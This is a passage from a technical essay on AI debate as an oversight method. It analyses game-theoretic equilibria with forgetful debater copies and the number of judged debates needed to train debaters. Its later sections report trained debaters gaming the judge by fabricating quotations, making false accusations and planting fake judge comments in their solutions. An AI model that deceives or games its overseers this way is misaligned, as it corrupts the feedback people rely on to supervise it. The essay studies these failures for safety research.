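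A reader of the post objected that a copy of Alice might not know what she knows, just as two copies of a person racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own puzzle. The reply was that the debaters should share activations as well as weights. Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because Alice's copies can answer consistently even if neither debater can find the flaw.

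### What hidden information buys

Theorists had studied games with forgetful players long before AI debate. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) consider two players who communicate only with a polynomial-time judge. Alice claims that the answer is yes, and Bob claims that it is no. The judge decides how much each of them learns about the other's moves.

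The table combines their results with related ones. Its entries apply to debaters who have unlimited computing power and play optimally. Alice's probability of winning must be at least 2/3 if the answer is yes and at most 1/3 if it is no.

| What the debaters know | Problems the judge can settle | Meaning of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, over many rounds | PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory |
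| Nothing of each other's single, simultaneous statement | Promise-S₂P | The side that is right has one statement that beats every opposing statement |
| Only their own single question from the judge | PSPACE | As above |
| Only their own exchanges with the judge, over many rounds, with perfect recall | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| The same, but Alice forgets | NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time |
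| The same, but Bob forgets | coNEXP | Every "no" has such a proof |

A single simultaneous statement adds little power, since S₂P lies within PSPACE. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues prove in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* that estimating the value of such a game is complete for promise-S₂P, so it is among the hardest problems in that class. "Promise" means that the judge has to be right only when the value is clearly above or below the threshold. The proof uses the fact that a debater can come close to the best mixed strategy by choosing uniformly at random from a relatively short list of statements. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible statements, a list of about 34,700 is enough to come within 0.1 of the value. Computing the exact value is much harder and raises the complexity to EXP, but a designer who learns only from verdicts never sees an exact value.

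Private questions make a larger difference when there are many of them. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) credits Koller and Megiddo with showing that games with perfect recall can't go beyond EXP, because their method solves a game in time polynomial in the size of its tree, which here is exponentially large. It credits Feige and Kilian with showing that such games can decide every problem in EXP, and that with one question each the class is PSPACE. Little was known in 2004 about games with a fixed number of questions greater than one.

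Forgetting can help the judge because a debater with a memory can fit each answer to the earlier ones, while a debater who forgets has to answer as if reading from a fixed table. Feigenbaum reports that the NEXP and coNEXP results hold even without a clear margin, but that the result for two forgetful players is not quite exact. The case with two forgetful players is the closest to the protocol of Barnes and colleagues, in which either debater may question the other.

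The number of moves also has to be bounded, because team games with hidden information and no limit on their length are undecidable, meaning that no computer program can solve all of them (Demaine and Heroor, 2014, *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*).

### Matching without a shared secret

Cross-examination gives a debater a reason to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium and illustrated this with a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. A team loses if its members play different moves, and they can't agree on a move in secret.

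The example needs a rule for when neither team matches. Suppose a coin toss decides the winner, as it does when both teams match on the same move. If every player chooses each move a third of the time, each team wins half the games. But Alice's team could switch to always playing rock. Bob's players would then fail to match two thirds of the time, and Alice's team would win all of those games. It would also win half of the rest, so its win probability would be 5/6. Random play is therefore not an equilibrium.

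No other pair of strategies is an equilibrium either:

1. By always playing one well-chosen move, a team can win at least half the time against any strategy. It can win more than half the time if the other team sometimes fails to match.
2. In an equilibrium, each team would therefore win exactly half the time, and neither would ever fail to match.
3. Players who choose independently can always match only if both always play the same fixed move.
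4. The other team could then switch to the move that beats it and win every game.

Approximate equilibria don't exist either, unless the approximation is very loose. Alice's team can guarantee itself at most a 17 percent chance of winning, by playing rock with probability 0.586 and scissors otherwise. By the same calculation, Bob's team can't hold the chance that Alice's team wins below 83 percent. Whatever the four players do, at least one team could raise its chance of winning by about 33 percentage points.

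#### One forgetful debater is enough

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, give an example in which only one player forgets. A footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets the choice, and chooses again just before kicking. The shot fails if the two choices differ. If they match, the goalkeeper has to guess the side to save it. The shooter can guarantee only a 1/4 chance of scoring, while the goalkeeper can't hold that chance below 1/2.

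The iceberg debate would have this form if Bob had to attack a step before hearing the copy's answer. Alice and her copy would have to choose the same meaning, and Bob would have to guess which one. In the actual procedure, Bob hears the answer first and can always attack the false step. The dishonest Alice therefore loses whatever she does, and an equilibrium exists.

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that a game has an ε-equilibrium whenever the highest win probability that Alice can guarantee is within ε of the lowest that Bob can hold her to. Conversely, if a game has an ε-equilibrium, these two probabilities differ by at most 2ε. So if an honest Alice can guarantee a 95 percent chance of winning, the two differ by at most 0.05 and a 0.05-equilibrium exists, however much her copies forget. Missing equilibria are therefore a concern mainly on questions where an honest debater can't guarantee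 a high chance of winning.

#### What a shared coin would change

Suppose the members of each team receive the same secret random number before the game. They can use it to choose the same move every time without the other team being able to predict it. Each team plays each move a third of the time, and neither can gain by switching. The shared number lets a team draw a pure strategy before the game instead of drawing a move separately at each information set. The two methods are equivalent under perfect recall, which the teams in this game lack.

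Teammates can share a random number without talking to each other. The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) suggest feeding the time on a common clock into a random-number generator. But if the opponents run the same program and can see the clock, they can work out the number too. A debate would need to include the same random number in the inputs of Alice and all her copies, but not in Bob's.

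Such a number would contain no information about the later debate, so the copies would still expose a debater who changes her story. The results for NEXP and coNEXP assume something similar. In Feigenbaum's account, each player randomly chooses a complete plan before the game and then follows it, even if that player forgets everything else. But with such a number, Bob could no longer predict what Alice's copies will say, and the argument about long computations requires that he can.

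### One forgetful player or several players

The proof for rock-paper-scissors lets both members of a team change their plans together. This is correct if the team is one player with imperfect recall. If the four members are separate players and each can change only their own plan, Nash's theorem applies and an equilibrium exists. Random play is an equilibrium, since nobody can gain by changing alone.

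There are also much worse equilibria. Suppose both of Alice's players always choose rock and both of Bob's always choose paper. Alice's team loses every game, but neither member can help by switching alone, because the team would no longer match and would still lose. The roles could also be reversed, so Alice's team wins none of the games in some equilibria, half or all of them in others, and intermediate shares in still others. The game therefore has no single value, unlike an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. In a debate, two copies of an honest Alice could similarly be stuck with the same bad definition, because changing it in only one place would look like a contradiction.

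Finding an equilibrium between teams of separate players is also hard. In 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues proved that the problem is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method for finding it.

A trained language model is closer to one forgetful player, because all its copies share the same weights and a training update changes them together. But training usually makes small changes. If both of Alice's players raise their probability of playing rock from 1/3 to 0.4 against random opponents, their team's chance of winning rises only from 50 to 50.3 percent. Always playing rock would raise it to 83 percent, but the gain from the first small step is almost too small to indicate this.

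Tewolde and colleagues describe a weaker kind of equilibrium that fits this situation. It requires only that no player can gain by changing one decision while leaving all others as they are, including others at the same information set. Such an equilibrium always exists, and its conditions are the same as those for a point where small changes in the probabilities bring no first-order gain. But it can be far worse than the best plan. In one of their examples, a lone player who goes left twice gets 1 and has no reason to change either move alone, although going right twice would give 2. Raising the 2 can make the loss arbitrarily large.

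### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

A designer who has the full game tree may still be unable to tell whether a game with imperfect recall has an equilibrium. Hansen and colleagues proved that deciding this is NP-hard for two-player zero-sum games, even without chance moves.

The proof turns a standard NP problem into a game. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Alice names a condition, forgets her choice, and names a condition again. She receives a large penalty if the two differ. Bob then gives a value to each variable in that condition, without knowing which condition he is answering for. Alice scores 1 if his values violate the condition and 0 if they satisfy it.

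If one assignment satisfies every condition on the list, Bob can play it and Alice can never score, so the game has an equilibrium. If no assignment does, Alice would like to vary her choice, but the penalty forces her to name nearly the same condition every time. Bob can satisfy that condition, and Alice then wants to switch to one that his values violate. The game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original problem has a solution.

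Tewolde and colleagues show that allowing approximate equilibria doesn't make the problem easier. Distinguishing games with an equilibrium from games without even an ε-equilibrium is complete for Σ₂P, one level above NP. A designer therefore can't rely on a general test and has to show that honesty guarantees a high enough chance of winning in the particular protocol.

A forgetful player without an opponent always has a best plan, but it can be hard to find. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 61 such problems. Some involve AI agents that must not know whether they are being tested or have been tested before, and others involve systems that have to delete private data. Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the best plan overall, failed on all but tiny problems.

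The team then looked for plans that no small change would improve. Regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better than those chosen so far, usually found such plans many times faster than gradient descent, and its plans were at least as good. It may be a promising way to train debaters with copies, but these problems had only one player, so the result doesn't show how two opposed debaters would behave.

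### Trying it with people

Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer to a question can return the debate to the round the question was about. The opponent confirms the answer, and the two replay the debate from there. A debate that ends without further backtracking has the same effect as cross-examination, since both sides could predict every answer they used. But a debater who is about to lose could keep claiming surprise, so the method depends on good faith. In theory, it could also take exponentially long.

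The second substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate and write notes that the judge doesn't see, while their partners wait outside. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her story, her partner reads the debate and the notes up to the earlier point and answers the same question as Alice. Bob's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which came from Alice's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Bob's team.

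Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version, and readers soon found flaws. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than a 50 percent chance of winning should issue a challenge, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. The challenge also shows Bob's partner more of the debate than Alice's partner has seen. One reader suggested using yes-or-no questions and letting Bob's team win whenever the two answers differ. Bob could then ask something so obscure that two honest partners would disagree, while dishonest partners could agree in advance to say yes to everything. Randomly reversing the question for one partner would stop dishonest partners from relying on that agreement, but it would not stop Bob from asking obscure questions.

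The team found cross-examination promising in several practical examples. The team's general goal was for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time within ten minutes.

An experimenter can easily copy a language model by running it again on a transcript that stops at the chosen point, so the method no longer depends on good faith. But models can also contradict themselves by accident, and the rule that lets Bob ask roughly ten times and quote one reply makes this problem worse. If a dishonest Alice's copies give a damaging reply 30 percent of the time, Bob has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one in ten attempts. If an honest Alice's copies do so only 5 percent of the time, he still has a 40 percent chance. A judge who saw all ten replies would find, on average, 3 damaging ones from the dishonest Alice and 0.5 from the honest one, which makes the two easier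 to tell apart.

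## How many judged debates it takes to learn an equilibrium

Every calculation so far started from a table of win probabilities, which debaters in training don't have. After each debate, the judge names a winner, and the debaters learn something about that one transcript. Theorists call this *bandit feedback*, after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine whose odds a gambler can learn only by playing. The *sample complexity* of a debate is the number of judged debates it takes to find an ε-equilibrium with high probability. This number largely determines how much human time or computation training takes, since each verdict requires a person or a run of the judge model.

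### Visible moves and a consistent judge

The easiest case is a debate with visible moves and a judge who always gives the same transcript the same score between 0 and 1. A debate with six turns and ten possible statements at each turn has a tree with 10⁶ leaves. The judge never has to score a leaf twice, so a million verdicts are enough.

Alpha-beta pruning can require far fewer verdicts. To prove that the value is v, a program needs a plan for Alice that guarantees her at least v and a plan for Bob that holds her to at most v. Alice's plan picks one statement at each of her three turns but has to cover all ten of Bob's options at each of his, so it leads to 10³ leaves. Bob's plan leads to another 10³. The plans share one leaf, where the debate ends if both debaters follow them, so the program needs 1,999 verdicts. If the judge only names a winner and does so consistently, 1,000 are enough,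 because a plan that always wins proves the value by itself.

The program reaches these best cases only if it examines the best statements first, and with a bad enough order it prunes nothing. A language model that can guess which arguments are strong should therefore need fewer verdicts than one that can't.

### The price of noise

When verdicts vary, a learner has to repeat debates to tell whether a statement is good or just won by luck. The error in an average of n verdicts shrinks only with the square root of n, so the number of verdicts needed to compare two statements grows with 1/gap², where the gap is the difference between their win probabilities. If both statements win about half the time but their win probabilities differ by 0.1, about 135 debates with each are enough for the better one to have the higher win rate 95 percent of the time. If they differ by 0.02, it takes about 3,400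 debates with each.

In a game tree, the learner must also find out how well the opponent can reply. Garivier, Kaufmann and Koolen (2016), in *Maximin Action Identification*, study games in which Alice makes one move and Bob answers it, like the software debate with visible moves. Their learner picks the moves for both sides, so it can try bad ones on purpose. It works as follows:

1. For every pair of an argument and a rebuttal, keep a *confidence interval*, a range that very probably contains Alice's win probability.
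2. For each argument, find the rebuttal that could still turn out to be the most damaging.
3. Test the argument that currently looks best, and the rival that could still overtake it, each against its most damaging rebuttal.
4. Stop when the interval of the leading argument lies above those of its rivals.

Garivier and colleagues give a bound for games with two arguments and two rebuttals, which applies to the software debate. If δ is the permitted probability of a wrong answer, the learner needs about 1,670 × ln(1/δ) verdicts when δ is small, or about 5,000 for δ = 0.05. Almost all of these verdicts are needed to compare Alice's win probability when she cites the review and Bob replies well (0.4) with her win probability when she cites the tests and he replies well (0.3). Ruling out the bad rebuttals, which give her win probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, takes about 4 percent of the total. With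 the judge who ignores the transcript 80 percent of the time, every gap between win probabilities shrinks to a fifth of its size, and the bound for δ = 0.05 rises to about 125,000.

Kaufmann and Koolen (2017), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification*, extend this approach to trees of any depth. Their learner computes an interval for each leaf and passes the intervals up the tree in the same way that backward induction passes up values. The bound on the number of verdicts is a sum over all leaves, multiplied by a logarithm. Each leaf adds 1/g², where g is the largest of three numbers:

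- the difference in value between the best and second-best opening statements;
- the largest mistake that either debater makes on the way to that leaf, measured by how much it changes the value;
- the tolerance ε.

A leaf that the debaters can reach only through a blunder therefore needs few verdicts. In an experiment with 10,000 random trees, each with three turns and ten options per turn, the method needed about 142,000 verdicts on average to find a good first move, compared with 2.25 million for an earlier method. A consistent judge would need to give at most 1,000 verdicts, one per leaf, so noise raised the number more than a hundredfold.

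Better methods may exist. On a small tree with three arguments and three rebuttals to each, the learners used about 2,400 verdicts, whereas Kaufmann and Koolen calculate a theoretical minimum of 457. A learner that reached this minimum would almost ignore four of the nine leaves, because it would test each inferior argument almost entirely against the rebuttal that defeats it. It would concentrate on the other five, and alpha-beta pruning also examines five leaves in the best case on a tree of this shape, so a noisy judge need not rule out pruning. Researchers also study the reverse problem of making an error as unlikely as possible with a fixed number of verdicts. A recent example is *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026).

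Finding an equilibrium takes more than finding Alice's best opening statement, because Bob must also have good replies to the statements that Alice doesn't make.

### A bound that covers hidden moves

Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, count the debates it takes to learn an equilibrium for both players. Their result applies to two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, whether moves are visible or hidden. Up to some further factors, the number of judged debates is

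(XA + YB)/ε².

- X is the number of Alice's information sets, and A is the number of moves she can choose from at each.
- Y and B are the same numbers for Bob.
- ε is the most that the two debaters could gain by switching strategies, added together. If the sum is at most ε, neither debater can gain more than ε, so the result is also an ε-equilibrium in the usual sense.

The products XA and YB count the separate decisions that each debater has to evaluate, and the factor 1/ε² again comes from noise. The full bound also contains an unspecified constant, a factor of H³ for a game with H rounds, and a logarithm that grows slowly with the size of the game and with the required confidence. With three rounds, H³ is already 27, so the formula is better for comparing protocols than for planning how many debates to judge.

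Bai and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least a constant times (XA + YB)/ε² debates in the worst case. The best earlier method needed on the order of (X²A + Y²B)/ε² debates, which makes the term for a debater with 100 information sets 100 times as large.

The debaters learn by self-play, and each needs to see only its own information sets, moves and payoffs. They need to know in advance which positions can follow which, but not the win probabilities. The equilibrium strategy is the average of all the strategies a debater used during training, but the last one alone may be far from equilibrium. To play the average, a debater would draw one of its past versions at random before each debate and use it throughout, so a developer would have to store old versions of the model.

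If a debater and its copies count as one player, cross-examination doesn't meet the requirement of perfect recall. The game may then have no equilibrium to learn.

### One hundred arguments a side

The formula makes it possible to compare a simultaneous exchange with a visible one. Let each debater speak once, with 100 arguments or rebuttals to choose from, and let ε be 0.1:

| | Alice's information sets | Bob's information sets | XA + YB | Judged debates, before constants |
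|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both speak simultaneously | 1 | 1 | 100 + 100 = 200 | 20,000 |
| Alice speaks first and Bob hears her | 1 | 100 | 100 + 10,000 = 10,100 | 1,010,000 |

Hiding Alice's argument from Bob reduces the number of judged debates needed by a factor of about 50, because it merges his 100 information sets into one. When he hears her argument, he has to learn a good rebuttal to each one separately, including those she rarely makes, and he can't use verdicts on rebuttals to one argument to learn how to rebut another.

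In the simultaneous exchange, 20,000 debates amount to only two for each of the 10,000 pairs of argument and rebuttal, far too few to learn the table of win probabilities. The debaters don't need the table, because each only has to learn how well each of its own 100 arguments does on average against the opponent's current strategy.

The difference depends on how much a debater hears before it speaks. Here are three versions of the debate with six statements and ten options for each, again with ε = 0.1. All three trees have a million leaves:

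| What the debaters hear | Alice's information sets | Bob's information sets | Judged debates, before constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each statement as soon as the other debater makes it | 10,101 | 101,010 | 111 million |
| Both statements after each of three simultaneous rounds | 10,101 | 10,101 | 20 million |
| Nothing from the opponent until the end | 111 | 111 | 222,000 |

Needing fewer judged debates is not a reason to hide moves, because hiding them changes the game the debaters learn to play. In the software debate, Alice's win probability at equilibrium is 0.4 if Bob hears her and 0.567 if he doesn't. Debaters who hear nothing until the end learn quickly, but they can't respond to each other, which removes most of the point of a debate.

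The debate with bluffing shows more clearly that a game can take fewer judged debates to learn and still produce false claims. XA + YB is 6 if only Alice knows whether her evidence is sound, and 8 if Bob knows it too. The game where only Alice knows therefore takes slightly fewer debates to learn, but one in five strong claims is false at its equilibrium.

### What hidden moves take away from a learner

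The formula describes the worst case. In easier cases, visible moves have two advantages that it doesn't show.

#### Learning one branch at a time

With visible moves, the value of the debate after Alice's opening statement depends only on the leaves below that statement. Kaufmann and Koolen's method relies on this to reduce everything that could follow an opening statement to one interval. A developer could therefore train debaters on each opening separately, in any order, and what Bob learned about answering one opening would stay correct if Alice later changed how often she used it.

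When moves are hidden, old verdicts become outdated as the opponent's strategy changes. If Alice starts citing the tests more often in the simultaneous software debate, the verdicts Bob collected earlier understate the advantage of b2. If each round becomes public afterwards, the debaters can still learn the later rounds separately, but within a round each has to keep adjusting to changes in the other's strategy.

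If a debater has a dominant strategy, such as honesty in the protocol of Li and colleagues, verdicts against an outdated opponent would still favour it, even when moves are hidden.

#### Faster learning with a pure equilibrium

*Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a pure equilibrium with a clear gap is also quicker to learn in games with one simultaneous exchange. The paper measures progress by *regret*, the average number of additional debates a debater would have won by using the best single argument throughout. If both debaters' regrets are small compared with the number of debates T, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium.

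In general, regret grows with the square root of the number of debates, T. Ito and colleagues prove that with Tsallis-INF, a known self-play method, regret grows only with the logarithm of T if the game has exactly one equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure. Going from 10,000 debates to a million multiplies the square root by 10 but the logarithm by only 1.5.

The gaps in this result measure how much a debater loses by switching away from its equilibrium argument while the opponent keeps to its own. The smallest possible number of debates for finding the equilibrium is, up to logarithms and constants, the sum of 1/gap² over all the other arguments on both sides. With 100 arguments a side and every gap equal to 0.1, this sum is 198 × 100 = 19,800:

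| Required ε | Debates in general | Debates with a pure equilibrium and gaps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 19,800 |
| 0.05 | 80,000 | 19,800 |
| 0.01 | 2,000,000 | 19,800 |

The last column doesn't change because the debaters find the exact equilibrium and have nothing left to refine. When all the gaps are equal, Tsallis-INF matches this number up to a constant. When the gaps vary and each side has 100 arguments, it may need up to about ten times as many debates. The method that always comes close to the minimum has to control both debaters, unlike self-play.

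The debaters' current strategies also approach a pure equilibrium of this kind, so a developer could keep the latest model and discard the others. For games in general, Ito and colleagues cite a guarantee that the error of the current strategies shrinks inversely with the sixth root of the number of debates. At that rate, halving the error takes 64 times as many debates.

A mixed equilibrium can be learned from fewer judged debates if it uses few arguments. If each debater randomises between only three of its 100 arguments, the main term of the bound gives about 25 times fewer debates than the general bound. Debates may usually have such equilibria, because most possible statements are irrelevant.

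Every debate with visible moves has a pure equilibrium, but Ito and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly apply to such debates. To fit one into a single simultaneous exchange, Bob would have to choose in advance a reply to every argument his opponent could make, and with 100 arguments a side he would have 100¹⁰⁰ such plans. Ito and colleagues leave games with several turns as an open problem. Their theorem also requires a unique equilibrium, which is a problem for debates in ordinary language. Two wordings of the best argument would win equally often, so the gap between them would be zero unless the learner counted them as one.

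### Why these counts don't fit debates in natural language

All of these results treat a debate as a table with a separate entry for every possible statement. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, Bob's critiques can have up to 100 words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word strings, too many for debaters to try each one even once. In *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) puts the number of strategies in a debate at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ or more, and says that none of the algorithms in his textbook on the subject are useful for a game of this size.

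A table also treats each question as a new game, so nothing that debaters learn about icebergs would help them count primes. Debate training can work only because language models transfer what they learn between similar arguments and questions. The formula therefore greatly overestimates how many debates they need. But no bound guarantees that they transfer the right lesson. For example, when Bob had no word limit, he learned across problems that the judge favours long critiques.

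#### Asking an oracle

In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoid the table by assuming that a debater can consult an *oracle*, an idealised procedure that searches all N possible arguments in one step. They think of a capable language model as a rough version of this oracle.

The simplest oracle returns the argument that would have done best against everything the opponent has said in past debates. A debater who always played that argument would be predictable, and in Matching Pennies an opponent could work out the next move and win every time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no cleverer use of this oracle helps in general. If the method has to run in a reasonable time, regret can still grow with √N, which is 2⁵⁰⁰ under Hazan's estimate of N.

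A *smooth* oracle adds a random bonus to each argument's score before picking the highest, which makes the debater harder to predict. Regret over T rounds with N possible arguments then grows with √(T ln N). If N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ln N is only about 693, so the debater's average regret falls to 0.1 after roughly 69,300 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

This number is not comparable with the earlier ones because it counts rounds, not verdicts. The oracle identifies the best argument using the rulings the judge would have made on arguments that nobody made. A real debater would have to learn how the judge rules from verdicts, which the count leaves out. Lechner and colleagues point out that debaters in this model never need to learn the judge's rule, and that the model assumes the equilibrium answer is correct. They say the same of a 2025 model by Buzaglo and colleagues.

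Chen and colleagues also tried adding randomness to debates between copies of GPT-3.5, with a third copy as the judge. The debaters argued about 100 easy reading-comprehension questions for up to five rounds, and after each round the judge gave them its probability for each answer. One version added random noise to these probabilities, another had the debaters sample their words instead of always choosing the most likely one, and a third did both. The third version led to significantly more correct verdicts than debates without added randomness (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because a standard correction for testing three versions would require a p-value below 0.017. The debaters also received no training, so the result is more about running debates than about learning to debate. Hazan described the algorithm as not yet practical, but expected the ideas about where to add randomness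 to be useful.

### One verdict per question

Lechner and colleagues propose a different measure that suits debate better, which is how often Alice proposes a wrong answer. In their model, every debate is about a new question, and the judge gives one verdict on it. The bound depends on how much the rules the judge might be following differ in their consequences, and it no longer has to include the number of possible statements.

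Lechner and colleagues define a quantity, the *debate learning dimension*, that equals the lowest limit on mistakes that debaters can guarantee if they cooperate and don't randomise. The debaters' task is harder than ordinary learning from examples because nobody tells them the correct answer. If a debate fails to establish Alice's answer, the answer may be wrong, or the arguments for it may have been poor.

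This also makes the debaters very sensitive to wrong verdicts. For every constant d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that debaters can learn with d mistakes from a perfect judge, but on which k wrong verdicts can cause mistakes in proportion to d × k. For example, if d is 10 and the judge is wrong on 100 of 10,000 questions, the debaters could make on the order of 1,000 mistakes. Their error rate would then be about 10 percent, compared with the judge's 1 percent. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees an answer after each question. If 100 of those answers were wrong, the learner would make about 140 mistakes on a comparable problem, ignoring constant factors.

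The wrong verdicts in this result are worst-case errors, occurring when they do the most harm. Random noise is less dangerous because judging the same transcript several times averages it out. But repetition would not remove a judge's systematic errors, such as a preference for long critiques, and debaters tend to find these errors during training.

### What happened when researchers trained debaters

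Without a usable bound, the best evidence on whether debaters approach an equilibrium comes from training them. Kenton and colleagues tested this in their experiment with mathematics problems. A level win rate for Alice against the current Bob doesn't show that the two are near an equilibrium, because the rate would also stay level if both were improving at the same pace. They therefore had each version of Alice debate versions of Bob from up to 5 percent of the training run earlier or later.

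Later versions of Bob did better against the same Alice for roughly the first 25 percent of training, and later versions of Alice did better against the same Bob until about 40 percent. After that, win rates were fairly stable and showed no clear cycles. Alice's accuracy on new problems levelled off at about the same point.

This is encouraging, since cycling was one of the main worries about self-play, but it is a weak test for an equilibrium. It shows only that neither debater consistently beats its opponent's recent versions, and both could have missed the same winning strategy. A stricter test would freeze Alice and train a new Bob against her until he stops improving. If he raised his win rate by 10 percentage points, the original pair could not have been an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 0.1. If he failed to improve, the pair might still not be at equilibrium, since he might have missed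 the strategy too. UK AISI lists a related open question, which is whether learning theory can detect that a model is stuck at a local minimum.

Several choices in the experiment affected how much the debaters could learn from each debate. Averaging eight votes gave a steadier reward. When the judge is equally likely to vote either way, the reward's standard deviation falls from 0.5 with one vote to about 0.18 with eight. Training two debaters was slower than training one, because Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch of debates trained Alice to solve problems.

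#### Learning to persuade a noisy judge

Bob's reward stopped rising early, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether he had reached the limit of his ability. They trained him on fixed solutions with the correct answers available. He learned to say accurately whether a solution was right when that was his task, but he improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too noisy or too stubborn. The 1/gap² rule makes this plausible. If a judge accepts a sound criticism only slightly more often than a bad one, Bob needs very many debates to learn that sound criticism wins more often. Improving the judge could then reduce the number of verdicts needed more than any change to the learning method would.

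The debaters also learned unintended behavior. One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded, because his reward depended on Alice losing. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems. With a weaker judge, who could not reason before answering and had to reply in under 50 words, he made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. This protocol has perfect information, so his bluffs did not depend on private information. Alice knew they were false but had no turn to respond.

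When Alice argued alone before the ordinary judge, she learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained them. She did not learn to do this when Bob was there as her opponent and critic.

In another test, Alice had instructions to give wrong answers, but training against Bob still brought her to about the same peak accuracy as usual. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because such behaviour might be harder to remove from a model that had learned it in training. In preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside Alice were no better than no critic. Allowing draws did not help either.

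#### Mixed results elsewhere

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had less favourable results. According to Kenton and colleagues, Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob learned to mislead the judge with spurious criticisms, and this got worse as training went on. Kenton and colleagues think the problems were too easy for the model, so the experimenters had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. That may explain part of the difference in results. But in Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, Bob also exploited the judge until they imposed a word limit, so success seems to depend on details of the setup that no current theory predicts.

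In one experiment, Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating several statements and keeping the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic through self-play gave little further improvement.

#### How many turns to train

Theory and experiment can be compared on the length of the debate. In the visible exchange with 100 arguments per side, letting Alice answer Bob's rebuttal with one of 100 replies raises the worst-case number of judged debates needed to learn an equilibrium from about one million to 101 million, so the extra turn has to bring a large benefit to justify the added debates.

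Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in giving Alice a rebuttal with the ordinary judge. With the weakened judge, a rebuttal kept the verdicts informative for longer and nearly restored the accuracy that debaters reached with the ordinary judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which used untrained debaters, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge, and a single critique provided almost all the benefit. A developer could reasonably start with one answer and one critique, and add a rebuttal only if the judge proves easy to bluff.
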